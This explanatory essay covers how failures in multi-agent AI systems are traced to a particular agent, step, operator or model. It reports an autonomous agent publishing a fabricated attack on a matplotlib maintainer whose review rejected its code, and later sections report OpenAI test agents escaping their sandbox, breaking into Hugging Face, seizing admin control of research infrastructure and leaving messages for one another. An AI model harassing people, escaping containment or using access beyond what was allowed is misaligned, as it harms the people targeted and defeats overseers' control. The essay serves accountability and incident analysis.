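In the 3–0 case, the first model's vote isn't decisive. If the second model had voted to approve, the result would have been 2–1, and switching the first vote would then have produced an approval. Changing one other vote is enough to make the first decisive, so $k = 1$ and the first model's responsibility is $1/2$. The same argument applies to the other two models.

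In a 2–1 rejection, either model that voted to reject could change the result by switching its vote alone, so $k = 0$ and each of the two has responsibility 1. The model that voted to approve has responsibility 0. In an 11–0 vote, five other models would have to switch before switching any one vote could change the result, so $k = 5$ and each model has responsibility $1/6$.

These numbers add up to 1.5 in the 3–0 case and 2 in the 2–1 case, so a court couldn't use them directly as shares of the electrician's compensation. They fit the intuition that an agent is less responsible for a bad result when others would have caused it anyway. But under this measure, a bank could lower each model's responsibility by adding more models that make the same mistake.

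The calculation also holds only if the three votes are separate. If all three models read the same wrong income, correcting that figure might reverse all three votes. The figure would then have responsibility 1, and the agent that supplied it would be the obvious one to repair. The votes are also not separate if a router sent all three requests to one model under different names, because the bank then counted one model's opinion three times. The trace must show which model cast each vote and what it read to establish whether the votes were separate.

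### Sharing out the lost chance of success

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, propose shares that do add up to one. They restart an agent many times from each point in a failed run and record how often it goes on to succeed. If $V(h_t)$ is the chance of success after step $t$, and $V(h_0)$ is the chance at the start, then the share of step $t$ is

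$$\rho_t = \frac{V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)}{V(h_0)}.$$

They applied this to single agents that write code, but the same calculation works for a team. Suppose the bank's team handles the electrician's application correctly in 80% of attempts. The chance of success is still 80% after the planner's request. It falls only to 50% when the searcher reports the wrong figure, because the verifier often catches such errors, and then to zero when the verifier confirms the figure. The searcher's share of the drop is $0.3/0.8 = 37.5\%$ and the verifier's is $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$.

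This is a compromise between the two earlier rules, and the split depends on how good the verifier usually is. If the verifier catches nearly every error, it gets nearly all the responsibility for the one it missed. If it never opens a tax return, the chance of success is already zero after step 2, so the searcher gets all the responsibility and the verifier gets none. That result is awkward for a developer, because a verifier that never checks anything needs repair. The measure compares a step with what the same agents normally do, so it can't detect a fault that is always there.

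### What a judge can find in a log

Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from teams of agents that software assembled automatically and 58 from hand-crafted systems. Human experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. A language model then tried to identify both by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it found a decisive error, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

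The gap between these scores exists partly because an agent usually acts several times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. The lower score, for identifying the step, usually matters more to a developer, because knowing that the searcher caused the failure may still leave thirty of its messages to read.

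Chen and colleagues suspected that the logs were part of the problem. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read, such as its instructions and the exact messages it received. They judged that a developer couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from such a log. For their benchmark, TraceElephant, they placed a program between the agents and their models that copied every request and response. They collected 380 runs of three systems, and 220 of those runs failed. Two of the systems are teams of agents. The third, SWE-Agent, is a single coding agent whose planning and tool-using parts the benchmark treats as separate components.

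The table shows how often a judge was right when Chen and colleagues removed parts of the trace. The judge here was an agent that could look up any part of the trace. "System description" covers the task, the agents' configuration and the system's design.

| What the judge could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No system description | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
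| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Recording the full trace instead of outputs alone improved step accuracy by about three-quarters, with no change to the judge. But the judge still missed the step in about seven in ten failures, even though it was given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, which nobody may have when an agent fails in ordinary use, average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 59.1% for the agent and from 30.3% to 26.1% for the step.

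Chen and colleagues then let the judge restart the system at a suspect step and test a different input or action. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more correct answers out of 220 across the three systems, which is weak evidence that re-running helps. Their method mostly replayed single steps, and a more thorough search might do better.

Errors near the start were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, a team with a central planner. The judge found the decisive step in 8% of cases when it was in the first third of the run, 19% when it was in the middle third and 52% when it was in the last. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, offer a likely reason. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page, and the rest of the run is a series of attempts to recover.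 The click looks harmless, while the later steps are full of error messages and failed retries. A judge that scores each step by how bad it looks will therefore tend to choose a step that is too late. Their method passes some of each step's score back to the earlier steps it drew on.

### Experts who disagree

All these scores measure how well a judge matches a human label, so they are only as good as the labels. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that a single correct label usually exists. They hired three experts through Upwork, a freelancing site, after interviews and trial annotations. The experts independently reviewed 289 logs from 121 team configurations. They marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done instead. They disagreed in up to about 60% of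 cases.

Experts sometimes disagree about which step caused a failure because they disagree about what a competent team would have done. In one example, two experts read the log correctly but mark different steps. One thinks the agents should have searched the web first, and marks the decision to start by writing code. The other finds both approaches acceptable and marks a later step. MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, therefore includes all the experts' answers and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, so a developer can start with the steps that everyone marked.

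They also argue that language models are much better at this task than Who&When suggested, because Who&When marks a judge wrong for naming a different but reasonable step. When they sampled several answers from a model, the answers covered many of the experts' views. Their criticism of the older scores is fair, but a test that allows several guesses and accepts several answers is also easier to pass, so fairer marking explains only part of the improvement.

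Other groups have found much more agreement. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes 486 failed runs, each labeled by three people. On the 400 runs from a benchmark called τ²-Bench, their agreement on the critical step was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On 86 longer programming runs, averaging about 120 steps, it was 0.67. In the first round of labeling for TraceElephant, agreement on a similar scale was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. These annotators were looking for one critical step, whereas MP-Bench's experts could mark as many as they liked, which left more room to disagree. The kind of task probably matters too. People seem to agree more when there is a clear standard for what the agent should have done than when several strategies would have been acceptable.

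Sometimes no agent is responsible for a failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs of agents that use software tools because nothing the agent did had caused the failure. A judge that must always name an agent would have wrongly blamed one in each of those 12 runs.

### Planting the errors

Researchers can avoid arguments about labels by causing the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step, injecting an error there and letting the run continue until it failed. Experts don't need to find the error because the step where it was injected is already known.

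Planted errors may be easier to recognise than real ones, though. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (October 2026), Xu and Gao tested whether a judge could score well without understanding the run. They trained a simple classifier that looks at the words of one step at a time, without seeing the task or any other step, so it can't notice that an agent has contradicted itself. The classifier picked the faulty step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another agent. Three general-purpose models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, read the whole ALFAgent runs and found the faulty step in only 56% to 59% of them.

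ALFAgent's runs also contained a cruder clue. The method of planting errors left the agent's written reasoning blank after the faulty step, so the last step with any reasoning was the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When they filled the blanks with ordinary reasoning about the task, the trained judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points.

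AFTraj, another benchmark, mixes planted errors with failures that happened naturally, so it allows a direct comparison. The table shows how often each method found the faulty step.

| Method | 108 planted errors | 55 natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that sees one step | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Trained classifier that reads a model's internal numbers | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
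| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

Both trained classifiers did far better on planted errors than on natural failures. The general-purpose models didn't show the same drop, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better on natural failures. A developer who chose a tool by its overall score would pick the classifier in the second row, which is one of the worst choices for natural failures.

Some of this gap may come from the subject matter, because every programming failure in AFTraj is planted and most of the natural failures come from other kinds of task. When Xu and Gao compared planted and natural failures within one kind of task, the gap for the word classifier shrank from 46 points to 12.5, and with only 68 runs, the remaining gap could have been chance. In a larger set of 468 such failures, the words of a step helped to locate planted errors but not natural ones. Planted errors therefore seem to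 leave recognisable traces in the text, but the table probably exaggerates how much those traces matter.

Researchers have begun to allow for this. Before testing its method on 1,228 failed runs, *BLADE* (2026) removes the background data that reveals where someone planted an error. A clue in the agent's own words would still remain.

Scoring rules can mislead as well. Xu and Gao found that on a third benchmark, Aegis, blaming every agent in the conversation scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming everyone.

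### Scores in autumn 2026

Scores on Who&When have risen a great deal since its release. By February 2026, Wang and colleagues could identify the agent responsible for a failure about 77% of the time. They identified the step responsible 52% of the time for automatically assembled teams and 29% for hand-crafted ones. Their method first rebuilds the log as a diagram of which step depended on which. In October, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reached 47.6% and 34.5% for the step on the same two kinds of team, using a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and a test set of half the logs. In the same month, *DeFA* (2026) reported up to 52.7% for the step on all 184 logs together, using GLM-5.2.

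These results aren't strictly comparable because the groups used different models and different parts of the data. But they suggest that the best methods now find the labelled step in about half of Who&When's failures, compared with one in seven in 2025. Planted errors are easier to find. *DeFA* reports that GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max found the step in 66% to 72% of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro just by reading the log step by step.

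Even when only one agent could be responsible, finding the faulty step can be difficult. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, left the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro out of their tests and described them as nearly saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress. But on ALFAgent, which is also a single agent, the models that Xu and Gao tested without special training found the faulty step in under 60% of runs. The near-perfect scores came from classifiers and judges that had learned the clues.

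The evidence from natural failures is more discouraging. Shen and colleagues had an agent attempt 150 real programming tasks eight times each. They chose 47 failed runs of tasks that the agent sometimes solved, and measured its chance of success at many points in each run by restarting it from those points, about 331 times per run. They then asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, to mark the first mistake in each run. In 26 of the 188 answers, the models reported no mistake, and in only 7 did they name the step where the chance of success fell most. At 107 of the 162 steps they marked, the measured chance didn't fall at all.

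GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also found a "mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs that the researchers had mixed in, while a human engineer did so in at most one. But the engineer was not clearly better at finding the step that mattered. The researchers tested 10 steps that the engineer had marked, and the chance of success did not drop at 5 of them.

This standard is arguably too strict, because a judge may have marked a real mistake from which the agent usually recovers, or a bad habit that had already lowered the chance of success before the step began. Small drops are also easy to miss with 16 restarts on each side of a step, the minimum used here, and the 47 runs came from only 21 tasks. Still, a judge that marks most successful runs as faulty is hard to rely on. Single-agent attribution looks solved only on benchmarks where the answer is partly visible in the text.

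### What the trace has to contain

TraceElephant's format is a good starting point for a usable trace. For the whole run, it records the task, the system's design and code, and each agent's instructions and tools. For each step, it records the agent's identity, everything the agent received and produced, and the raw exchange with any tool, including whether the tool call worked. The bank's developers would need most of this to settle the case of the two tax returns. They would need the verifier's instructions to know whether it should have compared the figures, its input to know whether it had the right return, and the tool log to know whether it opened the file.

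If a system uses a router, its record also needs the name and version of the model behind each step. TraceElephant's format doesn't list this information separately, and the EU's AI Act doesn't clearly require it.

Re-running requires even more, because the developer has to rebuild the files and programs the agent was working with. Shen and colleagues saved copies of each agent's working environment and checked after every repeated command that the output and files matched the original. They matched in 70 of 94 runs. The other runs printed values that changed every time, so nobody could confirm that the rebuilt state was the same. Agents that send emails or use live websites would be harder to replay than agents that edit code in a sealed environment.

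Full traces can expose private information. Each agent's input may repeat much of the conversation so far, so the electrician's tax return could appear in the trace dozens of times. A bank has good reason to restrict who can read the trace and how long it is kept, but both restrictions make it harder to find the agent that caused a failure.

### Repairing the wrong part

In the best results with full traces, TraceElephant's judge named the right agent about twice as often as the right step, so more than half of its correct answers about the agent came with the wrong step. A developer who trusts such an answer might rewrite the searcher's instructions to fix a search that worked, and leave the search that opened the wrong return unfixed.

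Shen and colleagues used data from earlier runs to calculate how restarting a failing agent at different points would change its success rate. Restarting at the point their measurements indicated raised the expected rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a judge had marked was slightly worse than doing nothing, lowering the expected rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. Restarting an agent isn't the same as rewriting its instructions, but both depend on knowing where the run went wrong.

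A mistaken repair can also damage a part that worked. If the bank makes its verifier stricter when the searcher was at fault, the verifier may start to reject correct figures, and more applicants will wait for a human to review their files.

The developer may not notice that the repair did nothing. The bank's team already handled the electrician's application correctly in 80% of attempts. After a useless change, the chance that five test runs in a row succeed is

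$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

So one time in three, the developer sees five clean runs after a useless change and concludes that it fixed the failure. Twenty clean runs would be much better evidence, since they would follow a useless change only about 1% of the time, but running a large team of agents twenty times can be expensive.

Testing the attribution before repairing anything often saves work. Xu and Gao mention a method called DoVer, which edits the step that a judge has blamed and reruns the system from there. If the bank's developers replace the searcher's £16,800 with £41,200 and the system repeatedly approves the loan, they have good evidence that the figure mattered. If the refusals continue, they can look elsewhere before changing any agent. But the test has the same limitation as the counterfactual definition. After a 3–0 vote, changing any one model's vote would not change the result,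 so testing the models one at a time would clear all three.

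## The matplotlib agent whose operator and models were unknown

Every method for finding a faulty agent starts from a log, which belongs to whoever runs the agents. Someone harmed by a stranger's agent doesn't have that log and may not know whose agent it is. Scott Shambaugh was in that position in February 2026.

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. The project runs on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and propose changes to it, known as pull requests. Coding agents had recently caused a surge of poor pull requests to matplotlib, so its maintainers required each new contribution to involve a human who could show that they understood the change.

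### A rejected change and a public attack

On 10 February an account named crabby-rathbun opened a pull request, part of which survives in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*. It replaced one way of stacking columns of numbers with another that took 24% to 36% less time in tests. Shambaugh later explained that he had found and measured this improvement himself, and had written it up as an easy first task for new programmers. The account's website described its owner as MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw. OpenClaw, then about two weeks old, is free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer and leave it to work unsupervised. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was meant for humans.

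The agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words and named Shambaugh in its title. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), the agent used his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, claimed that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as facts. It later published an apology but left the original post online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog.

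Nobody claimed the agent for six days after the attack, although it was still submitting code to other projects. Its operator then came forward anonymously in a post on the agent's blog. According to the post, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told it to blog often and mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the criticism it was getting, the operator told it to "act more professional".

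The operator also told Shambaugh that the agent had switched between several models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything it was doing. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and it soon stopped. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server it had used.

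### What the record shows

Shambaugh found from GitHub's public record of account activity that crabby-rathbun had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. People don't work like this, so the record is good evidence that software was running the account. It is much weaker evidence that nobody told the software to write the attack, because an operator could send a one-line instruction at any moment and the activity would look the same.

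The table separates the main claims by the evidence for them.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The account proposed the code and linked to the attack | GitHub's public record |
| Software was running the account | Inference from 59 hours of regular activity |
| A model wrote the attack | Inference from its style, its invented details and the speed of the research |
| The self-described operator controlled the agent's blog | The confession appeared there |
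| The operator neither ordered nor read the attack | The operator's word, and a comment by the agent |
| The agent used several providers' models | The operator's word |
| The published personality file is the one the agent used | The operator's word, and an incomplete copy posted by the agent |

The agent's support for the operator's story is weak evidence. The agent wrote that the operator's guidance came only after the attack, but in the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself. The operator could also have told the agent what to post, so the two accounts aren't independent.

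Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. The low last figure seems reasonable given the activity record. The split between the first two is much harder to judge, because most of the evidence fits both. For example, the operator's post has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight ones and read like AI writing. That suggests two writers, but a person can order an attack without writing it. A reader who commented on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) correctly objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt.

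Even if the operator gave no order, the cause is unclear. An OpenClaw agent reads a description of its personality from a plain text file called SOUL.md, which it can also edit. MJ Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", along with an instruction not to be "an asshole". It contained none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's safety training. The operator said they didn't know when two of the more combative lines had entered the file. A dated history of the file would show what changed and when, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward. Nobody can recover that history if the only copy was on the deleted machine.

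Despite this uncertainty, someone was responsible for the attack, though Shambaugh didn't know their name. Matthias's responsibility gap applies only when nobody could have known or chosen otherwise. By the operator's own account, they let an agent publish without review, told it to answer people without asking, and kept it running for six days after the attack, which looks like ordinary carelessness at best.

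The missing information matters more for fixing the problem, because a badly written personality file, an agent that rewrites its own instructions and a model that is too willing to attack people need different fixes. The entry *MJ Rathbun* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, records that the underlying model was not identified. The company that made the model may therefore not know that its model wrote the attack.

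### The accountability horizon

The operator's remark about providers is a small example of a problem that researchers had already named. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) study products that depend on a chain of services run by different companies. A firm's app might send text to a company that sells AI services, which rents its computers from a third company. Each company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with in turn. Its accountability horizon is the point beyond which it can't see the rest of the chain.

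Companies in an AI supply chain may not know what the others do, or even who they are. A company that makes a model often doesn't know what its customers use it for, while the customers don't know how the company trained or tested it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both to assess the risks. The chain can also change from one request to the next, depending on the data, so it may be possible to see the whole chain only after it has produced a result. A company that doesn't know who might later ask it for an explanation also doesn't know which records to keep.

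The electrician's bank could question the firm that sold it the document reader. Shambaugh was worse off because he had no contract with the operator or the model providers, and so no right to ask any of them for records.

| Party | What it could see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh | The pull request, the public profile and the blog | The code change |
| GitHub | The account's activity on the site and its email address | The account, and the blog, which GitHub also hosted |
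| Each model provider | The text sent to its own models, and the customer account that sent it | Its own models' answers |
| The operator | The instructions, the personality file, the choice of models and the agent's reports | The whole agent |

GitHub was in the best position to act without the operator. The terms that took effect on 27 April 2026 allow it to remove content that breaks the law or its policies. But GitHub may not have known who the operator was. A human must set up any machine account, which performs only automated tasks, and is responsible for what it does. This rule was in GitHub's terms by 2024, so GitHub could be sure that some human was responsible for crabby-rathbun in February 2026. However, a free account needs only a valid email address, and the April 2026 terms still treat a real name as optional.

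In the United States, Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub to hand over any information it had about the operator. That takes time and money, and an email address set up for an experiment may not reveal who the operator is.

The model providers probably saw more than the operator's remark implies. An agent normally sends its instructions and recent history with each request, because a model keeps no memory between requests. The provider whose model wrote the attack would then have received the personality file, the rejection and Shambaugh's name together. That should have been enough for it to refuse to write the post. It would not have known what the agent had done through other providers, and a refusal might have achieved little, since the operator could have sent the same request to another provider.

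Cobbe and colleagues discuss "know your customer" checks, which banks already carry out on new clients, as one way to see further along the chain. They note that such checks reveal only a step or two of it. With such checks, a provider would have known the operator's name in this case. But Shambaugh didn't know which provider to ask, and the provider had no reason to connect its customer with a blog post on GitHub. The post or the account that published it would have had to contain something traceable to the operator.

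### What an agent identifier would carry

Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners, and for platforms to be required to enforce them. Researchers had already been working on such a scheme. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) addresses problems very like his. After an incident, an investigator may not know whom to investigate, and it may be unclear whom to contact to shut down a faulty system. The paper proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, meaning a single session or running agent. It compares this to aircraft investigations, where investigators need to know which Boeing 747 was involved as well as what is true of all 747s.

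For MJ Rathbun, a useful identifier might include:

- a number for this agent, different from that of every other OpenClaw agent
- the operator's name, or a code that the issuer can match to a name
- the agent software and the models it may use
- an address for complaints and urgent requests to stop it
- an expiry date and a way to check whether the issuer has withdrawn the identifier.

An identifier's value depends on who issues it. If operators issue their own, they can write anything in them. A model provider could issue identifiers to its customers, but an agent that uses four providers would then have four, none of which covers the whole agent. An independent issuer could check the operator's identity once and issue a single identifier for all of the agent's work, as certificate authorities do for websites. Platforms would have to trust this issuer, and someone would have to pay for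 the checks.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South, Marro and colleagues, including Chan, builds on the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. It gives the person and the agent separate credentials and adds a record of what the person has allowed the agent to do. That record would be useful in a case like Shambaugh's. If the operator had authorised the agent only to propose code, a blog host could have seen that it had no permission to publish an essay about a named person. If the operator had authorised it to publish anything, the record would show that too.

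### How to sign and check one

A text label isn't enough to prove identity, because anyone can copy it. Shambaugh had the same problem when he asked the operator to come forward, since any stranger could have claimed to be that person. He therefore asked the operator to send him a unique key in a private message and post the same key on one of the agent's accounts, which only someone who controlled the account could do.

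Digital signatures do something similar automatically, for every request. The agent's software holds a secret number, the private key $sk$, which has a matching public key $pk$ that anyone may know. To sign a message $m$, the software computes

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m),$$

and anyone can then check whether

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) = 1.$$

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message. A platform such as GitHub could use this property.

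1. The issuer checks who the operator is, writes the identifier with the agent's public key in it, and signs it with the issuer's own private key.
2. The agent signs each request to GitHub, including the time, so that nobody can record the request and send it again later.
3. GitHub verifies the issuer's signature on the identifier and the agent's signature on the request.
4. GitHub checks that the identifier hasn't expired and that the issuer hasn't withdrawn it.

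Much of the technical groundwork exists. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published a standard for signing web requests in 2024. In 2025 it set up a working group, Web Bot Auth, to apply such signatures to bots and agents. In the group's basic design, a website checks a signature with a public key from a directory at the bot owner's web address. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. The signature links an agent to a web address, which is much more informative when the address belongs to OpenAI than when an anonymous person registered it last week.

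In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a wide initiative on agent standards, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper requested comments on a possible project and focused mainly on how organisations manage agents in their own systems. A bank that wants to know which of its agents opened a tax return would benefit from such a project sooner than a volunteer facing a stranger's agent.

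A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key sent the request. A human with the key could have typed the message. The signature also doesn't show which model wrote the text, since the operator can list four permitted models in the identifier and use a fifth. Establishing which model produced a particular post would require each provider to sign its model's output together with the model's name and version, and the agent's software to keep those signatures. Even then, customers would have to rely on the provider's honesty or on hardware attestation.

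### How many agents disclose themselves

Few widely used agents seem to come close to this. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and wrote to their developers. For most of the agents, they found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Some products were built to look like an ordinary person's web browser. These findings are evidence of what developers promise, and agents may disclose more than their documentation mentions. The index covers established products, so it provides little evidence about agents that people configure at home.

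Humans also pose as bots. Shambaugh mentions an early study from Tsinghua University which estimated that such people produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network intended for agents. It was unclear whether they typed the posts themselves or told their agents what to write.

MJ Rathbun disclosed that it was an agent, and Shambaugh closed its pull request for that reason. If disclosure mainly leads to rejection, it will probably stay rare, because operators who care most about getting code accepted have a reason to avoid it. A project that wants agents to disclose themselves may have to accept some work from agents with a named, responsible human, which is close to what matplotlib's policy already required.

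### Objections to identifiers

The most obvious objection to an identifier scheme is that people who plan to harass someone won't register their agents, so the scheme would mostly identify careful operators. But this objection may not apply to MJ Rathbun's operator. If the operator's account is true, they were careless rather than malicious and had already let the agent describe itself as an agent, so they might well have registered it if GitHub had required it. If the operator did order the attack, they would have had good reason not to register.

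Models that people run on their own computers are a harder problem. Shambaugh points out that these agents use a mixture of commercial and open models, on free software already distributed to hundreds of thousands of personal computers. No company can shut them all down, and no provider can require an identifier when the model runs on the user's own machine. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues therefore look at other firms that such an agent depends on, including those that rent out computing power or provide services it uses. MJ Rathbun needed GitHub whichever model it ran on. If its server was rented, as virtual private servers usually are, a hosting company could also have switched it off if anyone had known which company to contact.

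The main reply to both objections is that platforms can refuse unidentified agents. An operator may run any model at home, but the agent can't harm many people without reaching a website, a payment service or an inbox. Refusal works well for services that already know their customers, such as banks. It works less well for a site like GitHub, which has to recognise an unidentified agent before it can refuse it. MJ Rathbun worked through GitHub's command-line tool, which human programmers also use. GitHub could have flagged an account that was active for 59 hours without a break, but an operator can easily tell an agent to stop for eight hours each night.

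The only complete solution would be to make everyone, including humans, prove who they are. That would be a lot to give up to catch a few agents, since many people contribute to software under pseudonyms, some to protect themselves from stalkers or repressive governments. Shambaugh withheld clues to the operator's location because he didn't want a witch hunt, and a public register of operators would make one easier.

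A less intrusive scheme would keep the name with the issuer. The platform would see only a code, different for each platform so that companies couldn't combine their records, and the issuer would reveal the name only to a court or in defined emergencies. This would protect a careless operator from harassment while still giving the victim a way to reach them. But the issuer would hold a list of names that thieves and governments would both want. It seems sensible to limit such a requirement to agents that can do serious harm. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted for agents that make financial transactions or contact real people, and MJ Rathbun regularly contacted people.

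### What one would have changed in February 2026

An identifier would not have changed the rejection, since Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an agent. It might have made the attack less likely, though this can't be tested. An operator who expects to receive complaints personally has a reason to read the agent's blog posts before they go out.

The six days after the attack would probably have gone differently, because Shambaugh or GitHub could have used the contact address immediately. If the operator had ignored them, the issuer could have withdrawn the identifier, and every platform that required one would have refused the agent's next request. The operator could still have moved the blog to a host that didn't require an identifier, but the agent would have lost access to the projects it was meant to work on.

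Shambaugh would also have had someone to sue or complain about without relying on an anonymous confession. If the issuer had withheld the name, he would have needed a court order to get it, but he would have known which issuer to send the order to.

He would not have learned whether the operator ordered the attack. For that, he needed the messages between the operator and the agent, the dated versions of the agent's personality file, and a record of which model wrote each step. A court could have used an identifier to find out whose machine to preserve, but not to recreate those files after the operator deleted them.

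## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the search for its source

MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the machine that held most of the evidence. Five months later, a far larger group of agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and this time records survived on both sides. Those records were enough to identify the company running the agents within nine days. Working out which agents did what took longer, and part of that question may not have an answer.

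The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. During the testing, agents escaped their isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

### What Hugging Face knew about its attacker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system ran from start to finish. The company used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. It thought the attacker's software was probably based on a tool for security research.

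It could not name the operator or the model. It suggested that the model might be a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions, or an open-weight one that had none. Neither guess was right. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI itself was running with reduced safeguards.

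The statistical tests for model substitution would have helped little, because nobody outside OpenAI had a reference copy of the research model. Even a perfect match with GPT-5.6 Sol would have left every customer of that model under suspicion.

When Hugging Face sent the attacker's commands to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

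Hugging Face closed the flaws, revoked the credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, all without knowing who was responsible. This partly supports the sceptical view that control doesn't require identification. But although Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its systems, it couldn't switch them off. OpenAI's tests were still running, and on 19 July agents in them gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

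### Three matches on 20 July

The events of 19 July set off an alert at OpenAI. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, but nothing yet linked the activity to Hugging Face. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI describes how the two investigations met.

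1. Its staff found an account at an outside storage company where agents had been keeping credentials and tools.
2. Files from that account included credentials for Hugging Face, so OpenAI got in touch to have them replaced.
3. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion.
4. Hugging Face added that the name of an OpenAI server, and the same storage account, had appeared in its investigation.

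Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is the third step, in which OpenAI learned that it was the source by asking for a precaution that the victim had already taken.

The matching credentials were the weakest of the three links, and OpenAI says only that they made a connection possible. Its agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where another attacker could have found them too. The server name might also have had an innocent explanation, since OpenAI was a customer. But an unrelated attacker is very unlikely to have used the same credentials and storage account and also left traces of an OpenAI server. The agents' records later removed any serious doubt.

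Hugging Face logged events for ordinary security reasons, not to identify AI agents, and the agents carried no identifier. The credentials happened to serve as the shared request number that the electrician's bank lacked, because both companies could look them up in their own files. The match also depended on OpenAI making contact. If the agents had used a different storage account for each task and left no server name, the two companies might have investigated separately for much longer.

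### Warnings that came earlier

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The table shows how long OpenAI took to notice four kinds of activity and tell the public. Three of the disclosures came in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the talk to 5 August.

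| What agents did | Date | OpenAI noticed or made the link | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for one another on a shared server | 12 May | About 26 May (14 days) | By 5 August (85 days) |
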